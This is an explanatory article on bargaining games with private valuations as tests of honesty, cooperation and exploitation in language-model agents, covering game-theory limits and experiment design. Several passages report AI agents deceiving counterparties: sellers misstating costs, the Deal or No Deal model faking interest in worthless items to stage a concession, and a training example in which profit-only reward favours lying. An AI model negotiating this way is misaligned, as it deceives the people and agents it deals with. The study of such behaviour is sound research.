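# Bargaining games with private valuations as tests of cooperation and exploitation in language-model agents

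## What a bargaining game with private valuations is

In a bargaining game with private valuations, two agents try to agree on a price or on how to divide some goods. Each agent knows what the goods are worth to itself, which is its private valuation, but not what they are worth to the other. Economists have studied such games for decades as models of haggling between people. More recently, researchers have had language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, negotiate with each other in ordinary language, mainly to find out whether they cooperate or take advantage of each other.

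The simplest case is a sale. Supplying a chair costs a seller 40, and a buyer values the chair at 70. The seller will accept no less than 40 and the buyer will pay no more than 70; these limits are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The surplus, or total gain from the deal, is 70 − 40 = 30 at every price in that range, and the price determines how the surplus is split. At 55 each side gains 15, while at 65 the seller gains 25 and the buyer 5. If they fail to agree, each gets the disagreement outcome, which here is zero.

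If the seller truthfully writes that the chair cost 40, the buyer can offer 42 and refuse to move. The seller then has little leverage, since a gain of 2 is better than nothing. Likewise, a buyer that admits to a limit of 70 invites a demand for 68. Each side therefore has an incentive to withhold or misstate its figure. If the seller claims a cost of 60 and the buyer believes it, the lowest price the buyer will hope for rises from 40 to 60, and the seller can expect at least 20 of the 30. Nothing in the rules prevents this, because messages in these games are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, not binding, and impossible for the other side to check when they arrive. But the buyer can also lie. If the seller claims a cost of 60 and the buyer claims a limit of 50, no price suits both stated figures, and the agents may fail to make a deal that would have given them 30 to share.

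Agreement, then, creates the surplus and the price divides it. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of how information affects markets of language-model agents, reports the two outcomes separately. Its agents know only that costs and values each fall anywhere between 20 and 100 with equal chance. On that description about half of all pairs have a value below the cost, so an agent cannot tell at the outset whether there is anything to gain, and a truthful word on that narrow point helps both sides before anyone mentions a price. (The experimenters kept only pairs with a possible gain, but did not tell the agents so.)

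Agents can also reach agreement late. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a buyer and a seller negotiate quantity and payment. Only the buyer knew the demand, and delay reduced the surplus. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The delay used up 21–34% of the surplus that an ideal deal would have created.

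### Creating value and claiming it

When agents have several goods to divide, the total gain depends on who receives what, so disclosure can help them find a better deal as well as reveal that one exists. For example, agents A and B have a book and a lamp to divide. A values the book at 8 and the lamp at 2, while B values the book at 3 and the lamp at 7. If they share both items equally, each gets 5, and welfare, the sum of both payoffs, is 10. If A takes the book and B takes the lamp, welfare is 15. Neither agent can see which item the other values more, so they need honest disclosure to find the better division with any confidence.

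Finding it does not settle who claims what. Let the rules give an item to whoever claims it, and split it equally if both do:

| | B claims only the lamp | B claims both items |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims only the book** | A 8, B 7 | A 4, B 8.5 |
| **A claims both items** | A 9, B 3.5 | A 5, B 5 |

A gains 1 by claiming both items whatever B does, and B gains 1.5 by claiming both whatever A does. If both claim everything, they get 5 each and lose a third of the available value. A game like this, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but both are worse off if both do than if neither does, is a social dilemma. Claiming everything regardless of the values is called greedy play.

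Human negotiators feel the same pull, both in what they reveal and in what they demand. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) explains that negotiators can reach more efficient agreements by revealing their priorities, but that doing so gives the other side information to use against them. In its two experiments, negotiators who revealed their preferences did worse as a result. *The Inherent Tension Between Value Creation and Value Claiming During Bargaining Interactions* (Craver, 2011) adds that people disclose their basic interests, because otherwise they would never learn what they have to share, but distort the details by exaggerating how much they want things they think the other side values. A might write that the lamp matters a great deal to it, in the hope that B will agree to share it. If B does, A's payoff rises from 8 to 9 and B's falls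 from 7 to 3.5.

*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) names these structures, using pizza as an example. The number of slices that each of two hungry people gets is a distributive issue, since one person's gain is the other's loss. The amount of cheese is a compatible issue if both like cheese. A game is integrative when it has several issues and the two sides weight them differently, so that someone who cares most about a thick crust can give up slices to get it. The sale of the chair is purely distributive once both sides know that a deal is possible, while the book and the lamp make an integrative game. An agent can do well at one kind of game and badly at the other, and a high price for the seller doesn't show whether the pair found the best division.

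### Honesty, cooperation, hard bargaining and exploitation

To call an agent "cooperative" in such a game can mean several things, and an agent may have one of them without the others.

Honesty concerns messages. A seller that writes that its cost is 40 is honest, and one that writes 60 is lying, but much of what agents write falls in between. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, rate it on a scale from 0 to 4: outright lies, misleading but technically true statements, withholding without lying, openness while still pursuing one's own interest, and full helpfulness even against one's own interest. In one of their negotiations a seller whose true limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a "fair price". The top of the scale arguably measures generosity more than honesty, since an agent can be completely truthful and still want a good deal. (Words such as "lying" and "believing"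 describe how the text works in the game. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use them as metaphors and do not attribute real intentions to the models.)

Cooperation, in contrast, depends on the offers agents make. A seller that falsely claims a cost of 50 and then settles at 55 has lied but still split the surplus evenly. Honest agents can also fail to cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, a coin-division game designed by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, some agents told each other the truth about what determined their values and then claimed every coin.

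A seller can bargain hard without saying anything false by asking for 68, declining to discuss its costs, and waiting. The buyer gains only 2 if it gives in.

Exploitation is the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it, in ordinary moral usage, as taking unfair advantage of someone, which does not include using a weakness in a chess opponent's defence. A deal can be exploitative even if both parties gain from it. For bargaining games, it is more practical to define exploitation narrowly, as gaining at the expense of an agent that cooperates or believes what it is told. A buyer that pays 65 because it believed the seller's false claim that its cost was 60 is exploited in this sense, even though it is 5 better off than with no deal. The payoffs would be the same if the seller had reached 65 through patience alone, so telling exploitation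 from hard bargaining requires looking at the messages as well.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose the buyer opens by volunteering its true limit of 70, and the seller, without making any false statements, asks for 69 and gets it. Under the narrow definition this is exploitation, because the buyer cooperated by disclosing its limit and did worse as a result. A professional negotiator might call it ordinary bargaining, so the designer of a game has to decide how to classify such cases before scoring them. A related term, exploitability, refers to how much an agent loses to an opponent trained or chosen to take advantage of it.

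Whether hard bargaining is a fault depends on whom the agent works for. A seller's agent that volunteers its client's cost of 40 and accepts 42 is honest, but it gives away most of what its client could have earned. The buyer has its own representative or can look after itself, so the seller's agent is not responsible for protecting the buyer. Lawyers work under rules written for this situation. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person, but according to the accompanying comment, a lawyer generally has no duty to inform the opposing party of relevant facts.

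These rules do not ban every false statement. Under the conventions described in the Missouri comment, estimates of value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. The ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game* describes an opinion in which the American Bar Association's ethics committee took the same view, allowing a negotiator to hide the bottom line and play down the client's willingness to compromise. But the committee did not allow a negotiator to tell a union that a benefit would cost the employer an extra $100 per employee when the real figure was $20. In the chair example, "I won't go below 60" would probably be allowed as posturing, while "it cost me 60" looks much more like the false $100 claim. An honesty score that compares messages with reservation prices may well count both as deceptive.

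AI developers have begun to set their own standards. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, Claude negotiating for one person against another person's agent should be honest and considerate toward the other party "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". Claude can therefore bargain hard but, given the document's general emphasis on high standards of honesty, probably has less room to bluff than lawyers do.

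### Why researchers test language models this way

Much of the earlier work on learning in social dilemmas used small neural networks trained from scratch, with no social norms to begin with. These networks tended to become selfish when each learned only to maximise its own reward. Language models, by contrast, write free text, so they can disclose information, bluff, exaggerate or promise in the same medium that people use. Piche and colleagues point out that language models also carry human-like social norms from their training. This leaves open whether those norms protect them in a social dilemma or wear away when training rewards only profit. A habit of trust may also make them easy to exploit.

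Davidson and colleagues give further reasons for testing models with negotiation. A fixed set of questions may leak into a model's training data, and it becomes too easy as models improve. A negotiation unfolds afresh each time and gets harder as the opponent gets better. It also runs over many turns, so occasional behaviour is more likely to appear. In their games, each agent sees only its own payoff table and must work out from the conversation what the other wants.

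Agents are also starting to bargain for real customers. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI and other companies are rolling out agents that shop for consumers, though retailers may not support this yet. The Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes Meta's agent Muse offering to phone an internet provider and negotiate a lower monthly bill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents haggled over the real belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals.

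### The machine-learning terms

Some studies only observe how existing models bargain. Others train the agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a score for the outcome, and is adjusted to make high-scoring actions more likely.

The agent's policy is its rule for acting. It sets how likely the agent is to produce each possible message or offer, given everything it has seen so far. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. The reward is the number the agent receives, for instance the price minus the cost. The return is the total reward from some point to the end of the game, often with later rewards counting for less. A single sale has only one reward, so the return equals the reward. In a game of ten rounds, a lie that increases the reward in round two may lower the return if the other agent finds out and retaliates in round three.

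A return of 15 is good if the agent usually earns 10 and poor if it usually earns 25. This reference level is called the baseline, and an action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the baseline. One way to get a baseline is to train a second network, called a value network, to predict the return. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids training a second network by having the agent attempt the same task several times and comparing each attempt with the group.

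Suppose the seller with a cost of 40 makes four attempts. In the first, it reveals its cost and sells at 45, for a profit of 5. In the second, it doesn't disclose its cost and sells at 55, for a profit of 15. In the third, it claims a cost of 55 and sells at 60, for a profit of 20. In the fourth, it claims a cost of 75, the buyer leaves, and the profit is 0. The group average is 10, so the advantages are −5, +5, +10 and −10. Training then makes the text of the second and third attempts more likely, with the stronger reinforcement for the third, and makes the text of the other two less likely. Because the reward measures only profit, training favours a moderate lie over revealing the true cost, even though no one asked for a dishonest seller.

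In own-profit training, each agent is rewarded only for its own payoff and treats the other agent as a part of the environment that its behavior doesn't change. That assumption fails when the other agent is also learning, because a buyer that has heard enough false costs from sellers may stop believing any cost a seller reports.

The choice of opponent also matters. In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, which is convenient because the opponent improves along with the agent. Researchers also use self-play as a test, but Davidson and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other opponents, so they also run cross-play, in which different models negotiate with each other. A model that shares freely can score very well against its own copy and then lose badly to a different model that exploits its willingness to cooperate.

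## Working out what honest and dishonest play can achieve

A pair of agents that captures 84% of the available gains may be doing as well as selfish agents can, or it may be losing the rest needlessly. The best that selfish agents can do depends on the rules and on how the values are distributed, and a designer can usually calculate it before running any agents. The useful figures are what two open and fair agents would earn, what an agent gains by taking advantage of an honest partner, and what two purely selfish agents would earn against each other.

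### The even split

When both agents know both values, the usual reference point is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over what each would get without a deal. In the chair sale, with a cost of 40 and a value of 70, a price p gives the product (70 − p)(p − 40). This is 125 at a price of 65 and peaks at 225 at a price of 55, halfway between the cost and the value.

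Nash wrote down conditions for a reasonable outcome and showed that only the outcome that maximizes the product meets them all. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who use the solution to judge their buyers and sellers, list four conditions. The outcome must be efficient, so that no alternative helps one agent without hurting the other. Agents in identical positions must get the same payoff. Measuring one agent's payoff in cents instead of dollars must not change the outcome, and neither must deleting options the agents would not have chosen anyway.

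The price is exactly in the middle only because payoffs here are linear in price, meaning that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. If the buyer's payoff were instead the square root of what it saves, a common way to model caution about risk, the product would peak at a price of 60 and the buyer would pay more. This matters if a prompt tells the buyer that its client is desperate for the chair. If the desperation doesn't affect the score, the reference price remains 55, but if it does, the designer has to recalculate that price.

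The same rule works for several goods. In the book-and-lamp example, the product is 8 × 7 = 56 if A gets the book and B gets the lamp, and 5 × 5 = 25 if they share both equally. No other division beats 56. Here the Nash solution also maximises welfare, but it does not always do so. If A valued both items far more than B did, welfare would be highest if A took everything, but the product would then be zero.

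To compare sales of different sizes, *Who Should Know What?* rescales the product to 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², where p is the price, v the buyer's value and c the seller's cost. An even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. The score falls slowly as the price moves away from an even split. In the chair sale, a price of 60 gives the seller twice the buyer's gain but still scores 0.89.

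### Selfish agents that cannot see each other's values

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) worked out what selfish agents do when each knows only its own value. They used a double auction, which *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) also describes. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade. Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

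If both agents are honest, the buyer bids v, the seller asks c, and every profitable pair trades. The average gain across all pairs is 1/6, including the half that have nothing to gain from trading.

A buyer facing an honest seller can gain more by bidding below its value. If it bids b, the chance that the seller's ask is lower is b, and the average of those lower asks is b/2. The average price is therefore 3b/4 and the buyer's expected gain is b(v − 3b/4), which is largest at b = 2v/3. A buyer with a value of 0.9 should bid 0.6. It loses the gains from trading with sellers whose costs are between 0.6 and 0.9, but it saves more than that on the price it pays the others.

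The seller can do the same in reverse, and each then has to allow for the other's shading. Against asks that lie evenly above some lowest ask a, the buyer's best bid works out at 2v/3 + a/3. Against bids that lie evenly below some highest bid t, the seller's best ask is 2c/3 + t/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with zero cost, so a = t/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so t = 2/3 + a/3. Solving the pair gives a = 1/4 and t = 3/4, and hence:

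- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12;
- the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

These two rules form an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing its rule while the other keeps its own. The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.483 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.517, so they lose a deal worth 0.2. Across all pairs, a gap of size d between value and cost has density 1 − d. Integrating d(1 − d) from 0 to 1 gives 1/6, the average gain if every profitable deal is made. Integrating from 1/4 to 1 gives the average gain under these rules, 9/64, which is about 84% of that. The agents lose 44% of the profitable deals, but these are the deals with the smallest gains.

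| | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Seller honest, buyer bids 2v/3 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 89% |
| Both play the equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |

So the double auction is a social dilemma too. A buyer can raise its gain by a third by exploiting an honest seller, whose gain falls by more than half. An honest seller also does worse against an equilibrium buyer, averaging 0.053 instead of the 0.070 it would get by playing its own equilibrium strategy. A low bid is hard bargaining rather than a lie, but a false claim moves the price in the same way if the other agent believes it.

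The figures scale to any range. *Who Should Know What?* uses a range from 20 to 100, so the required gap of 1/4 becomes 20. The buyer that values the chair at 70 bids 60, the seller with a cost of 40 asks 53.33, and they trade at 56.67. If the seller's cost were 55, it would ask 63.33, which is more than the buyer's bid, and they would not trade.

The double auction has other equilibria, and some yield much less. In one, both agents treat 1/2 as the only possible price and trade whenever it suits both, which yields an average gain of 1/8, or 75% of the possible gain. In another, the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, so they never trade, yet neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Two selfish agents that achieve well below 84% of the possible gain have therefore not necessarily made a mistake that either could fix alone.

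### The Myerson-Satterthwaite limit

It would be natural to blame the auction for the missing 16% and look for better rules. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no better rules exist. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one good, and it has several conditions:

- the value and the cost are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range;
- the two ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes profitable and sometimes not;
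- both agents care only about their expected monetary gain;
- each can refuse to take part after learning its own value;
- nobody outside the deal adds money.

Under these conditions, no rules can lead selfish agents to trade in every case where the value exceeds the cost. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) recall in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that the Chatterjee-Samuelson equilibrium is the most efficient one possible in the uniform case.

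The proof can be sketched briefly when values and costs are uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose some rules made every profitable trade happen. A buyer with value v would then trade with probability v, the chance that the cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + e, could copy that buyer's moves and earn ev more on average, so the rules must give it at least that much more. Adding these steps from 0 to v shows that a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller with cost c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two agents therefore need at least 1/3 on average, but the trades create only 1/6. The rules could work only if an outsider paid the difference.

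Many experiments with language models do not meet the overlap condition. Miceli-Barone and colleagues split each price band in the middle and take the seller's limit from the lower half and the buyer's from the upper half. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so every possible pair could trade at a fixed price of $2.10 without disclosing anything. As they note, this differs from Chatterjee and Samuelson's setup, where the ranges can overlap. A game in which trade is always profitable does not test the theorem. Private information does not make any failed deal unavoidable in such a game, and a 98% deal rate does not contradict the theory.

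*Who Should Know What?* is an intermediate case. Its ranges overlap but it uses only profitable pairs, so the 84% average over random pairs is the wrong benchmark. A designer can instead apply the rule to each chosen pair and count those with a surplus of at least 20. This is still only a rough guide, because the agents alternate offers instead of submitting sealed bids. In one condition the experimenters also told the agents whether a profitable price existed. The value and the cost are then no longer independent from the agents' point of view, so the formulas above do not apply.

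Published limits need the same care. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) compare their agents' trade rate of roughly 92% with a bound of around 74% from related models. They acknowledge that no existing theory fits their setting, in which the agents had no information about the other side's value. The limit for uniform values is 84%, so a comparison is meaningful only if the designer has calculated the limit for the distribution in use.

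Changing when the agents can walk away also removes the limit. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, point out that full efficiency is possible if the agents agree to take part before they learn their values. The rules can then pay each agent according to the gain its report is expected to bring the other. In the uniform case, charging each agent a flat 1/12 on joining would cover the shortfall. Buyers would still gain on average, but a buyer whose value turned out to be below about 0.41 would have done better by staying out. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an experiment that enrols its agents before drawing their values and doesn't let them withdraw afterwards for a payoff of zero.

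### When talk can carry information

Letting the agents talk before they bid doesn't raise the limit on what selfish agents can achieve, because that limit applies to any set of rules, including talk followed by an auction. Talk can still affect which deals happen, and in more complex games it can increase what both agents earn, even if both would lie whenever lying earned them more.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to explain when a claim can be believed without proof. Sally knows her own ability, and a firm must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. If she is happy only in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

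Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) analysed the cases in between, where interests partly agree. Suppose Sally's ability t lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and she would like the firm to think it is t + b, a little higher than it is. She doesn't want to exaggerate more than that, because she would end up in a job she can't do. Exact claims can't work, because if the firm learns to subtract b, she adds it back on. Rough claims can work if b is small enough. Suppose b = 0.1 and she can say only "low" or "high", with "low" meaning below 0.3. The firm then estimates her ability at 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If her true ability is 0.25, she would like the firm to believe 0.35. The estimate of 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so she truthfully says "low". A smaller conflict of interest allows finer categories. In this version of the model, where she minimises the distance to the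 belief she wants, even two categories stop working once b reaches 0.25.

When a buyer and seller haggle over a price, the seller's talk can be informative even though every seller wants the buyer to think its cost is high. A seller also wants the buyer to stay, and sellers with low costs have more to lose if the buyer leaves. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* that talk before an auction can matter for this reason. An agent that says it is keen makes further negotiation more likely but weakens its position on price. A seller with a cost of 5 may accept that, while one with a cost of 65 may prefer to sound indifferent and risk losing the buyer. In that case, the remark "I'm keen to sell" is some evidence that the seller's cost is low.

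What honest and dishonest play can achieve depends on how the agents set the price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser let a buyer and a seller exchange as many messages as they like, after which the seller posts a final price. They prove that with a single good, talk of this kind cannot make either side better off than silence. In one of their examples, the buyer's value is $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%, and the seller's cost is $40 or $0, with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Without talk, the seller always charges $50, and the two earn a combined $14.40 on average. If buyers with values of $100 or $10 said "A", buyers with a value of $50 said "B", and the seller believed them, her best price after "B" would be $50. After "A", it would be $100 when her cost is high and $10 when it is low. The average total would rise to $18.30, and both sides would be better off. But a $50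 buyer would gain nothing by saying "B" and $24 on average by saying "A". Every buyer would therefore say "A", and the seller would learn nothing about the buyer's value from the message.

Talk can benefit both sides once the good comes in more than one version. Suppose a car dealer has one car, red or blue, which cost her $30, and the buyer doesn't yet know its colour. Half of all buyers are sticklers, who will pay $40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who will pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to enthusiasts. If buyers first name their favourite colour and it matches the car, she earns more by dropping the price to $40 and selling to the sticklers as well. A buyer who named the wrong colour would lose the discount on the car they prefer, so telling the truth is also in their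 own interest. Talk raises the dealer's average profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's average gain from $0.50 to $2.

However, revealing true information doesn't always benefit the person who reveals it. In another of their examples, a seller of two goods asks which one the buyer values more and then sets her prices. The buyer's best answer is the truthful one, but the seller's profit rises from $335 to $339 and the buyer's gain falls from $15 to $11. Refusing to answer doesn't help, because the seller can treat silence as one of the two answers.

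A designer therefore gets only weak evidence of honesty when an agent truthfully says which of two items it prefers, because the agent may simply be following its own interest, as the car buyers do. Truthfully stating a reservation price in a single sale, before the other side sets the price, is stronger evidence because self-interest is a much harder explanation to support. Repeated play also makes talk useful in Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's model.

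Even where talk could help, selfish agents may ignore it. If listeners treat every message as noise, speakers have no reason to make their messages informative, so listeners are right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin explain that this "babbling" equilibrium always exists, though they find it absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie to each other. People start from the literal meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

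### People beat the limit by talking

Valley and colleagues had people play the double auction with private values on both sides and let some of them communicate before bidding. Those who could communicate captured more of the possible gain than any equilibrium allows, especially when they met face to face. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared one-shot auctions of this type in which the parties talked in person, exchanged written messages or had no contact before submitting offers. The written version is the closest to what language models do.

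Valley and colleagues attribute the extra efficiency to what they call dyadic strategies, in which the two parties use the conversation to agree on one price that reflects both their values, and then both submit it. When the pair with a value of 0.6 and a cost of 0.4 play the equilibrium, the buyer's bid is 0.033 below the seller's ask, so they don't trade and gain nothing. If they talk and both submit 0.5, they each gain 0.1.

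These results are consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies to agents that misstate their values whenever they gain by it. Farrell and Rabin, commenting on an earlier version of the experiment, took it as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. Saran showed in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* that the theory is consistent with the experimental results if even a small share of players always reveal their true values and say that they are keen to trade. The other players remain strategic and use the conversation to signal a tougher position.

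*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people keep shading their bids even under rules that make bidding their true value the best choice whatever the other side does. Shading there costs them money and helps nobody. This is evidence against the idea that people are honest bargainers by nature, and it suggests that the results with talk come more from the conversation itself than from a general preference for truthful bids.

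If two language-model agents average more than 84% in the uniform double auction over enough random pairs, at least one of them is not playing as a selfish equilibrium player would. It may be disclosing its valuation honestly, believing what the other agent says, or aiming for a fair price out of habit. The total alone doesn't show which. Pairing each agent with an opponent that bids 2v/3, or the seller's equivalent, shows how much of the gain depends on a cooperative partner.

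### Disclosing only to those who disclose

All the limits so far arise because an agent can lie about its value, so they need not hold when agents can prove their values. Suppose a buyer can show the seller a document that proves what the chair is worth to it. Buyers with the lowest values will show theirs to get a low price. The seller will then assume that anyone who shows nothing has a higher value, which gives the next-lowest buyers a reason to show theirs. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until nearly every buyer has disclosed.

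An agent sometimes withholds proof of its private information because the proof would reveal more than it wants to show. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries close to war over territory. One could avoid war by letting inspectors see that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other could then attack. So it may refuse, and the countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

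DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to let agents commit to disclosing private information only under certain conditions. Each agent delegates its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other agent's device. The device reveals its owner's information and carries out an agreed plan only if the other device will do the same. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side, which in a sale could mean refusing to trade. The strong country can then reveal its weak point only to an opponent already bound not to attack it.

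They prove that any achievable division of the gains can be an equilibrium of such a game, as long as each agent, knowing its own value, expects at least as much as it would get under punishment. This includes every fully efficient outcome. In the uniform sale, the agents can trade whenever v exceeds c and split the gain evenly, for an average of 1/12 each. The proof of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem fails here because, when both agents must show their true values, a buyer with a higher value can't copy one with a lower value, so nobody has to pay agents to be honest.

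Two programs that each run the other to check whether it will cooperate may never finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program avoids this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise running the other program. The programs' random choices are linked so that the chain of checks always ends. This design leaves the program slightly exploitable. By deviating, an opponent can gain at most the largest payoff in the game times 1/(1 − ε)² − 1, which is about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01.

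The assumptions are demanding. Agents must be able to prove their private information, read each other's code, and be sure that this code controls the other agent's behaviour. They also need a shared source of randomness and must agree in advance which of the many efficient divisions to aim for. Reading an agent's code might itself reveal its private value, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. They concede that neither present-day AI systems nor human institutions have these abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

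In an ordinary chat between two language models, "I'll tell you my limit if you tell me yours" is cheap talk like everything else. But the designer controls the environment and knows both values, so the game can privately ask each agent whether to disclose its value, and reveal both true values only if both agree. The agents can then no longer lie about their values, but they can still bargain hard over the price, so full efficiency also requires the game to enforce a division that both accepted when they opted in.

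## Choosing how values, messages and offers work

The rules of a bargaining game determine which lies are possible, which benefit the liar, and whether they can be detected, so an agent may look honest under one set of rules and deceptive under another. Before comparing agents, a designer has to decide what they bargain over, how their private valuations are set, what they can say, how an offer becomes binding, and whether they will meet again.

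### Dividing items or agreeing a price

In a sale, the main thing an agent can lie about is a single number, so the experimenter can easily find false claims by comparing a statement such as "it cost me 60" with the true cost of 40. But unlike a game in which two agents divide several items, a sale can't show whether they can find an arrangement that suits both of them better.

Several later games build on the one in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has its own hidden value for each kind of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. The players exchange messages until one of them declares a deal. Each then separately enters the division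 it thinks they agreed on, and if the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they can also give up, and both score zero.

In one of the published games, a person and a model had three books, three hats and a ball to divide. The person valued each book at 2 points, and each hat and the ball at 1. The model valued each hat at 2 points, and each book and the ball at 1. Both opened by asking for the books and the hats. They agreed that the person would get all the books, for 6 points, and the model would get the hats and the ball, for 7. Their combined score of 13 is the highest possible for these items, while the reverse division would give a combined score of 7.

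In another game, the model used the tactic that made the paper well known. The pool held four books, two hats and a ball. The model valued each hat at 5 and everything else at zero, while the person valued each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The model offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, including the books it didn't value. When the person refused, the model asked for just the hats, giving up the books as if making a concession. The person accepted, and the model scored 10 to the person's 6. Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive simply by pursuing a high score. The agents were small networks that first learned to imitate dialogues between people, who were generally honest, and then used further training or planning ahead to earn more points.

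However, the experimenter cannot detect the bluff from the final division alone. The 16 points are the most this pool can yield, and the deal is also the Nash bargaining solution, with a product of 60, compared with 40 if the person had received one of the hats. A model that honestly asked for both hats from the start could have reached the same deal. To find the bluff, the experimenter has to compare the messages with the private values, which is easiest when some items are worth exactly zero to one agent. If the books had been worth 1 point each to the model, asking for them could have been sincere. Even here the model only asked for the books and never said it liked them, so a scorer that looks for false statements would miss the tactic.

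*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) turns Deal or No Deal into a family of games by changing only the rewards. Each player receives its own points plus λ times the other player's points. With λ = 0 this is the original game. With λ = 1 the players share one goal, and the deal above would earn each of them 16. With λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss, and the same deal would earn them 4 and −4. The cooperative version is a useful control because neither player has any reason to hide or exaggerate, so a pair that fails there too probably lacks skill. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with its own copy in only 6.8% of games, whether the goal was shared or not, so its failures in the original game aren't evidence of selfishness.

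Some games with several goods offer no gain from trade. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform where language models play several kinds of bargaining game. In its resource exchange game, one agent starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y, and each has the goal of maximizing its total resources. The two always hold 60 units between them, so if every unit counts the same, a trade can help one only by hurting the other. GPT-4 often offered 10 X for 3 Y, giving diversification as its reason. That trade loses 7 units, but the model may have interpreted the vague goal as favoring a balanced stock. Giving each agent a stated value for each good would remove the ambiguity and give the agents information worth disclosing.

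More items and issues also make a game harder to play. Piche and colleagues used only coins in Trust-and-Split partly because Liao and colleagues had found that models with up to 70 billion parameters struggled to negotiate over several items across several rounds. Stronger models can probably handle more complex games, but long negotiations still make training expensive.

### How values are drawn and who knows them

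In one set of NegotiationArena's sales, the seller's cost is between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value is between 60 and 80, so a single fixed price, such as 50, works for every pair. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' rice sales also have a fixed price that works for every pair. Games like these can test how agents divide the gain from a trade and whether they lie to get more of it, but not whether private information prevents deals that would benefit both sides.

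Rules that keep scores comparable can give away private information. In the game with four books, two hats and a ball, if the model had known how Lewis and colleagues drew the values, it could have narrowed the person's values to two possibilities before the first message. The model valued the books and the ball at zero, so each had to be worth at least 1 to the person. The hats also had to be worth something to the person, because at least one type of item had to have value for both players. Since the person's values were whole numbers and the pool had to total 10, each book had to be worth 1. Either each hat was worth 1 and the ball 4, or each hat was worth 2 and the ball 2.

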